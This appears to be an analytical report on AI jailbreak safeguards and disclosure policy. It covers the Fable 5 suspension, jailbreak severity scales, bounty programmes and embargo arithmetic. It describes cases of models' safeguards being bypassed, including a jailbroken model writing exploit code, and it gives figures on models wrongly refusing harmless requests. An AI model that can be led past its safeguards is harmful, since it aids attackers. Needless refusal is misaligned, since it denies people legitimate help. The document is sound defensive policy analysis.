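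The argument applies only when the weaker model is capable enough for the attacker's task, and it also depends on the subject. The random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, though the judge may have missed some. The test therefore doesn't show that attackers could easily get help with biological weapons from either model.

Refusals can protect people even when a model with weaker safeguards is available. An attacker who tries several companies' models leaves records with each company, which creates more chances to detect him. He may also give up, or settle for something less ambitious, before he finds a model that will help.

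FAR.AI proposes a shared minimum standard based on defences that some companies already use. Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of protection, including separate filters for requests and answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal signals. They think the two strongest models did well because their developers had spent more than a year improving such layers, though external testing can't confirm which layers were responsible. If Grok and Gemini reached the same level, the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would also provide more protection, but the gain would be smaller for any ability that an open-weight model already offers.

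### False positives and computing costs

Stronger safeguards also block more legitimate work. OpenAI says the cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on its previous models, but can also hinder harmless users. The company lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model.

A tenfold increase in blocking potentially harmful requests can mean much better protection, many more false positives, or both. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company used to block 100 of every million requests and now blocks 1,000. If only 300 in a million are actually harmful, at least 700 of the blocked requests are harmless.

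OpenAI reports that its monitors catch 94.8% of harmful content in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity in deliberately difficult tests. It doesn't give a corresponding rate for harmless requests blocked, so readers can't tell how much this protection affects ordinary users. Anthropic has reported such a rate for its own classifiers. The rate fell sharply between an early system and its successor, so more protection doesn't always require blocking more harmless requests.

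OpenAI gives figures for the models' own refusals, which are separate from its classifiers. In tests, GPT-5.5 wrongly refused about 8% of harmless biology questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%. On the most dangerous biology requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 4.2% with GPT-5.5 to 5.7% with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI calls a slight safety regression. The newer model is more useful to biologists, and OpenAI is relying on its other layers of safeguards to catch the additional unsafe answers.

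Checking every message also takes computing power. OpenAI limits this by having a fast classifier look at every conversation and pass on only those that involve biology or cybersecurity to a slower model, which reasons about whether to block the answer. Suppose, hypothetically, that the slow check uses 20% as much computing power as answering the request, the fast one uses 1%, and the fast one passes on 5% of requests. Checking then uses an average of 2%, instead of the 20% needed to run the slow check on everything. However, if the fast classifier misses a harmful request, the slower model never sees it.

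Finding weaknesses before release can be expensive too. OpenAI searched automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, using computing equivalent to running one standard AI chip for over 700,000 hours, or about 80 years. Four private organisations also tested the safeguards over more than a month. Smaller developers may be unable to afford similar testing, but they could block many known jailbreaks for much less by using methods other companies have already described.

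False positives also give legitimate users a reason to leave. If a classifier keeps interrupting a security engineer's work, the engineer can switch to a less protected model, just as an attacker can. A company that tightens its safeguards may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't, which makes it harder for any company to raise its standards alone.

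## The dispute over publishing jailbreaks

AI developers can fix only the jailbreaks they know about. Someone who finds one can report it privately to the developer, post it online, sell it or keep it secret. In June 2026 Amazon instead reported one to the US government, and Anthropic had to withdraw its newest model a day later.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11 to share a report on how its researchers had got past the new model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

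Axios' sources gave different accounts of what happened on June 12. An official said the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain the threat. The letter imposing export controls arrived at 5:21 pm and, Anthropic says, also lacked specific details. It barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it cut off all users, and Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 pm.

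Anthropic said that day that the technique had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. On June 30, it added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic says every other model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. It called the finding a borderline case involving routine defensive work.

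Some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme and now heads Luta Security, read the Amazon report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions software defenders normally ask, and that AI models need to answer them. She is well qualified to judge, though Anthropic gave her the report. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also calls the jailbreak minor at most, though Techzine admits it knows very little about the details.

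Anthropic's argument has two weak points. The code demonstrating an exploit seems to go beyond routine defence, because Anthropic's later list of tasks puts exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block. And the fact that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities doesn't show that the technique would have failed on harder ones. An administration official told Axios that the government didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell below the level Mythos had set. On that view, a bypass of Fable 5 is more worrying than the same bypass of a weaker model, whatever the researchers found with it.

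A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the suspension by fixing the problem or pausing access, instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. In its response to the directive, Anthropic said that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to justify recalling a model, no leading developer could release a new model.

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic had trained the classifier. By Anthropic's own figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. Fable 5 returned on July 1. CyberScoop describes weeks of negotiation with the White House and the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, according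 to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result a "fragile truce".

Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, government testers thought highly of the safeguards that had alarmed the White House.

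Amazon's report led to a repair within 18 days, although nobody had published the technique. Few others who find a flaw could get it fixed this way, since an independent researcher can't call the White House and expect a response. The process was also very disruptive, because every customer lost access to the model. Axios doesn't say whether Amazon warned Anthropic first, as coordinated disclosure would require. A developer that can lose its main product over a single report may respond faster to the next one, but it also has more reason to discourage reports or play them down.

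### How to score a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, or "informational", to CJS-4, or critical, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the scores:

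- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has.
- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort and skill he needs to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- *Discoverability* is how easily he can get hold of it.

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. For example, they might raise it if the developer cannot quickly block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unrepaired flaw.

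Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious software vulnerability from 2021. If someone had used a jailbroken model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious because it gave attackers something new. A jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell today rates only CJS-0, even though the model does the same thing, because every scanner already detects the vulnerability and the capability gain is zero.

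In this example, the vulnerability became common knowledge, but the jailbreak did not. If someone makes a secret jailbreak common knowledge by posting it on a forum, its discoverability score rises and its other three scores stay the same, so the increase in the total measures the danger added by its circulation.

Anthropic proposes to use the scale to decide how urgently to respond. Dealing with public jailbreaks first makes sense, but it also gives impatient finders a reason to publish. If a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and hears nothing for a month, posting it would raise its score and probably prompt a faster response. Anthropic could reduce this incentive by promising to fix confidential reports within a set time.

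If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon jailbreak would probably have been CJS-0, because it gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. By measuring capability gain against other models, the scale builds in the argument that Anthropic had made in its own defence. The argument is reasonable, but it is odd that a model's unrepaired jailbreaks become less serious on the scale if a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

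In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, released the first version of its own framework. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports that the Forum will test it on different jailbreaks and take public comments until December 21. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then. The article also finds the two proposals strikingly similar. Anthropic co-founded the Forum, but Tom's Hardware couldn't confirm that the company helped write the framework.

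| | Anthropic's draft | Frontier Model Forum's Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest if the answers match a specialist's work or greatly speed it up | Highest if the model can attack about as well as it could without safeguards |
| Range of tasks | Zero if the jailbreak works on only one vulnerability | Zero if it works for only one action or target; highest if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
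| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill | Zero if an expert has to guide the model; highest if a novice can run an automated attack |
| Ease of obtaining the jailbreak | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential; highest if it is public | Zero if finding it takes a lot of computing, privileged access or special equipment; highest if anyone can look it up |

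The Forum scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of the four criteria and also adds up the scores. Suppose a jailbreak gets 2 on each of the first three, and 0 on the fourth because it was very hard to find. Its total is 6 out of 12 while it stays secret. Once someone posts it, the fourth score rises to 3 and the total to 9.

The Forum also treats capability gain as the most important of the four factors and uses it to set a minimum and maximum for the final rating. Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak with only a small capability gain might still be rated fairly high if it is broad, easy to use and public. The Forum's maximum should make that less likely.

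Anthropic's draft doesn't make clear how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but that a trusted reporter has kept confidential. A jailbreak "so easy to find that it might as well be public" gets the full score for discoverability, but one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The Forum's version, as Tom's Hardware describes it, seems better here because it is based on how hard the jailbreak is to find, not on whether one finder keeps it confidential, and if one person found it in an afternoon, others probably will too.

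Not every scoring system considers circulation. 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws, uses this formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*:

Score = 10 × (0.25V + 0.15M + 0.30R + 0.30F)

V is the share of AI companies affected, M the share of models, R the share of subjects on which the jailbreak works, and F the average quality of the answers. A jailbreak that works on three of five companies, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with 80% quality, scores 6.95. Publishing the jailbreak doesn't change its score. This is reasonable for deciding how much to pay the person who found it, but a developer can't use the score alone to decide which jailbreak to fix first.

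Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares these efforts with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. It argues that the software industry took two decades to learn that it needed a standard way to discuss severity because it could never eliminate such flaws. A shared scale might have helped in June by making Anthropic and the government say whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept, though it would not have settled a disagreement about acceptable risk.

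### What software flaws can and can't teach

The software industry also had a long dispute about publishing flaws. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, it ended in a compromise in which researchers stayed silent for a few months so that the company could fix the flaw, and then published. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has taken in reports, helped companies agree on fixes and then published advisories. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure, which offers some support for holding details back at first.

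However, a flaw can still be exploited until people install the fix. Android phones use a version of Linux, whose developers publish their fixes openly. Phone makers take time to pass each fix on to their customers, and in the meantime anyone can read it to find the flaw. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether AI agents could turn these public fixes into working attacks on phones that hadn't yet received them.

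The researchers started with 152 vulnerabilities reported over 33 months. The agents triggered 38 of them from an ordinary app and built working attacks for 17. A successful attack took a median of 14.3 hours and $321 in AI model fees. An attacker would spend more than that per success, because failed attempts also cost money. The researchers adapted some of the attacks to real Pixel phones, where 12 of 14 trials succeeded.

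The fixes took a median of 181 days to reach the Pixel phones. This is probably an underestimate, because it covers only eight cases in which a phone received the fix during the study. For the Android software that Google supplies to phone makers, the median delay was 21.5 days among versions that got a fix, but at least 71.4 days when Shehada and Qian included versions still without one. Nearly two-thirds of the Pixel system releases they checked contained at least one studied vulnerability that was already public when the release came out.

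An AI company that runs its own models doesn't have this problem. When Anthropic updates a classifier, every user gets the new one at once, and nobody outside the company can read the change to work out what it was for. A three-month embargo would have been about five times as long as the 18-day Fable 5 repair, but only half as long as the median delay for the phones. Embargoes on jailbreaks of hosted models can therefore be much shorter than embargoes on flaws in phone software.

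But repairing a jailbreak is usually less final than repairing software. A good software patch removes the error that made an attack possible, while a retrained classifier only recognises the attack more often, and small changes in wording have revived old jailbreaks. Publishing the full text after a repair can therefore still help attackers, who may adapt it until it works again. To account for this, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their work in general terms after the fix while keeping the full prompts and harmful answers confidential.

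Publishing a jailbreak also does less than publishing a software flaw to help potential victims protect themselves. A company that learns its mail server has an unrepaired flaw can switch the server off. People who might be harmed by someone using a jailbroken chatbot can't do anything with the text of the jailbreak. Customers and governments may need to know that a model's safeguards are weak, but they can learn this without seeing the prompt.

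A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is like a flaw in a component that many programs use. Every company has to fix it, so an embargo has to last until the slowest has finished. If three companies take 5, 18 and 60 days, publishing after 18 days exposes the third company's users, but waiting 60 days may leave that company under no pressure to hurry. An open-weight model is most like a phone that no longer gets updates, so publication may never become safe.

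### Confidential bounty programmes and their critics

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that reward outsiders for finding jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply, be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI's terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications, and that Anthropic's forbid disclosure without its consent even after the company has fixed the flaw.

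Secrecy is easiest to defend for these subjects, where a single answer could help someone kill many people. Paying people who report jailbreaks also gives them an alternative to selling on the black market. Anthropic has warned that people may sell jailbreaks there if they have no legitimate, well-paid way to report them.

Critics object mainly to how much the agreements cover and how long they last. A researcher who finds a method that works on models from several companies may not be free to tell the other companies, and cannot warn a government if the developer does nothing. Moussouris asks why anyone would sign such an agreement "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially if the organization may not pay. Some capable testers may already be staying away. When OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users on the forum Hacker News complained that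 participants couldn't speak publicly and had no recourse if the company rejected their findings.

Researchers outside these programmes have fewer options. Testing for harmful answers usually breaks the developer's rules, so researchers may fear legal trouble if they report what they find. Where Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta have programmes for reporting security flaws, they exclude jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots that included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

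Developers may have legal reasons for staying silent. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies recording the risks of their models may create evidence for later lawsuits against them. A clear rule that ignoring a credible report also counts as negligence would give companies the opposite incentive.

After the suspension, Anthropic set up a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a finding without signing a non-disclosure agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risks. The timing makes this plausible, but openness is also easier to justify for software vulnerabilities, which defenders can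 repair, than for nerve agent instructions.

### An independent clearing house

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their criteria for judging jailbreaks, accept reports all year, and limit confidentiality to what would help an attacker. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would check who is submitting a jailbreak, grade it against a common standard, and tell every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time. After a limited embargo, the finder could publish an account of the work and collect a bounty funded jointly by the developers. The clearing house would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks affect each model and how long developers take to fix them.

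These figures would be especially useful because outsiders have little besides companies' own accounts and occasional stories like Barton-Cooper's. Both men have a stake in the outcome, since Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks himself and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. But the clearing house would help others check their complaint that developers ignore reports.

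A clearing house would also create new risks. It would hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal, though it could reduce this risk by deleting the full prompts once developers had confirmed their fixes. Telling every affected developer at once would increase the number of people who could leak a method, and checking identities would deter researchers who prefer to stay anonymous.

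Some channels for sharing information and reporting flaws already exist. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists an information-sharing agreement from March 2025 and a progress update from February 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to reveal how much its members use the agreement. In July 2026, researchers from six universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is at an early stage and can't achieve much unless developers respond to the reports.

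Google doubts that disclosure programmes are the right way to deal with jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the company as saying that fixing jailbreaks takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", so it prefers users to report problems through its products. They reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, as *Rapid Response* found. Google is right that people can still find another class, as the UK AI Security Institute did in every round of its work with OpenAI. But a company that can't fix every weakness quickly still benefits from hearing about the worst ones.

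Google's reporting tools also seem poorly suited to this purpose. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them, they could mark an answer as unsafe or report it as unlawful, but couldn't describe the method that had produced it. Someone with a universal jailbreak would therefore send Google one bad answer out of the thousands the jailbreak could produce.

### Publishing to force a repair

Researchers who get no answer, or who won't agree to stay silent permanently, sometimes publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they may do this to get attention, to retaliate or to force a quick fix. They cite an independent researcher's recent release of six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning to companies that make legal threats or break their promises. But they still consider it unsafe to publish a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it.

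People who publish jailbreaks have a reasonable complaint if a company ignores private reports. A public jailbreak embarrasses the developer and lets anyone check whether the fix works. It also alerts every other developer whose models have the same weakness. But publication gives a working method to people who would never have found it, and the finder can't take it back if the fix is slow.

Someone who finds a jailbreak can also announce it without revealing it. Pliny, who posted the alleged Fable 5 jailbreak in June, decided in July 2026 to withhold what he claimed was a universal jailbreak. This puts some pressure on the developer and gives attackers little to copy, though it may encourage them to look for the same weakness. But other people can't tell whether the claim is true. Anthropic had disputed Pliny's June claim even though he had posted material for others to examine.

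FAR.AI used a more convincing version of this approach when it published a leaderboard with counts of jailbreaks but withheld the working prompts. This suits an organisation with a reputation and contacts at the companies. An unknown researcher would need someone trusted, such as the proposed clearing house, to confirm the finding.

### Speed, trust and what attackers already know

People in this dispute mostly agree that a developer should have time to fix a dangerous jailbreak before it becomes public. They disagree about how much time the developer should get and whether the developer will use it to make the fix. A simple calculation shows how the answers depend on the number of attackers who already have the method.

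Suppose attackers who already know a jailbreak use it *a* times a day, and publication would raise this to *b* times a day until the developer fixes it *t* days later. Publishing at once then allows *bt* uses. If the finder instead waits for an embargo of *E* days, attackers use the jailbreak at most *aE* times before the deadline. If the developer still hasn't fixed it by then and the finder publishes, another *bt* uses follow. Let *p* be the chance that the developer fixes it in time. The expected number of uses under the embargo is at most

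aE + (1 − p)bt

which is lower than *bt* whenever *p* is greater than *aE*/*bt*. Suppose, for illustration, that people would use a published jailbreak 100 times a day and the developer would take four days to fix it, for 400 uses in all. The table shows how likely a repair during the embargo must be for waiting to be better, if a developer that does fix it always takes until the last day.

| Uses a day before publication | 30-day embargo | 90-day embargo |
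|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any chance above zero | Any chance above zero |
| 1 | More than 7.5% | More than 22.5% |
| 5 | More than 37.5% | Never better |

Waiting to publish does no harm if no attacker knows the method, so even a slim chance of a repair justifies it. But if attackers use the method five times a day, a 90-day embargo allows up to 450 uses, more than publishing would, and the finder should insist on a shorter deadline. Even the 90-day embargo would be worthwhile if the developer usually fixes jailbreaks within a week, because attackers would have much less time than assumed in the table.

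The calculation treats every use as equally harmful. That is a poor assumption for weapons of mass destruction, where publication might give the method to the one person able to do great damage with it. This is a reason for longer embargoes and stricter confidentiality on those subjects.

Trust in a company affects *p*, and the evidence for that trust varies between companies. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks that the UK institute reported before GPT-5.6 was released, while SpaceXAI apparently ignored a report about a chemical weapon. A researcher could sensibly accept a longer embargo from OpenAI than from SpaceXAI. But the UK institute is a government body, and OpenAI may not give an unknown researcher the same attention.

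People who find a jailbreak rarely know how many attackers already have it, because criminals who sell access to jailbroken models keep their methods secret and the developer may not notice them. The strength of a model's safeguards offers a rough guide to how widely attackers already have jailbreaks for it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI reports finding no universal jailbreaks for the two models with the strongest safeguards, but many for the other two it tested. One more jailbreak for Grok 4.5 would probably give attackers little they couldn't already get, so the main reason to report it is to help SpaceXAI improve its safeguards. A working universal jailbreak for Fable 5 would be much rarer, and publishing it before the developer fixes the flaw could do far more harm.
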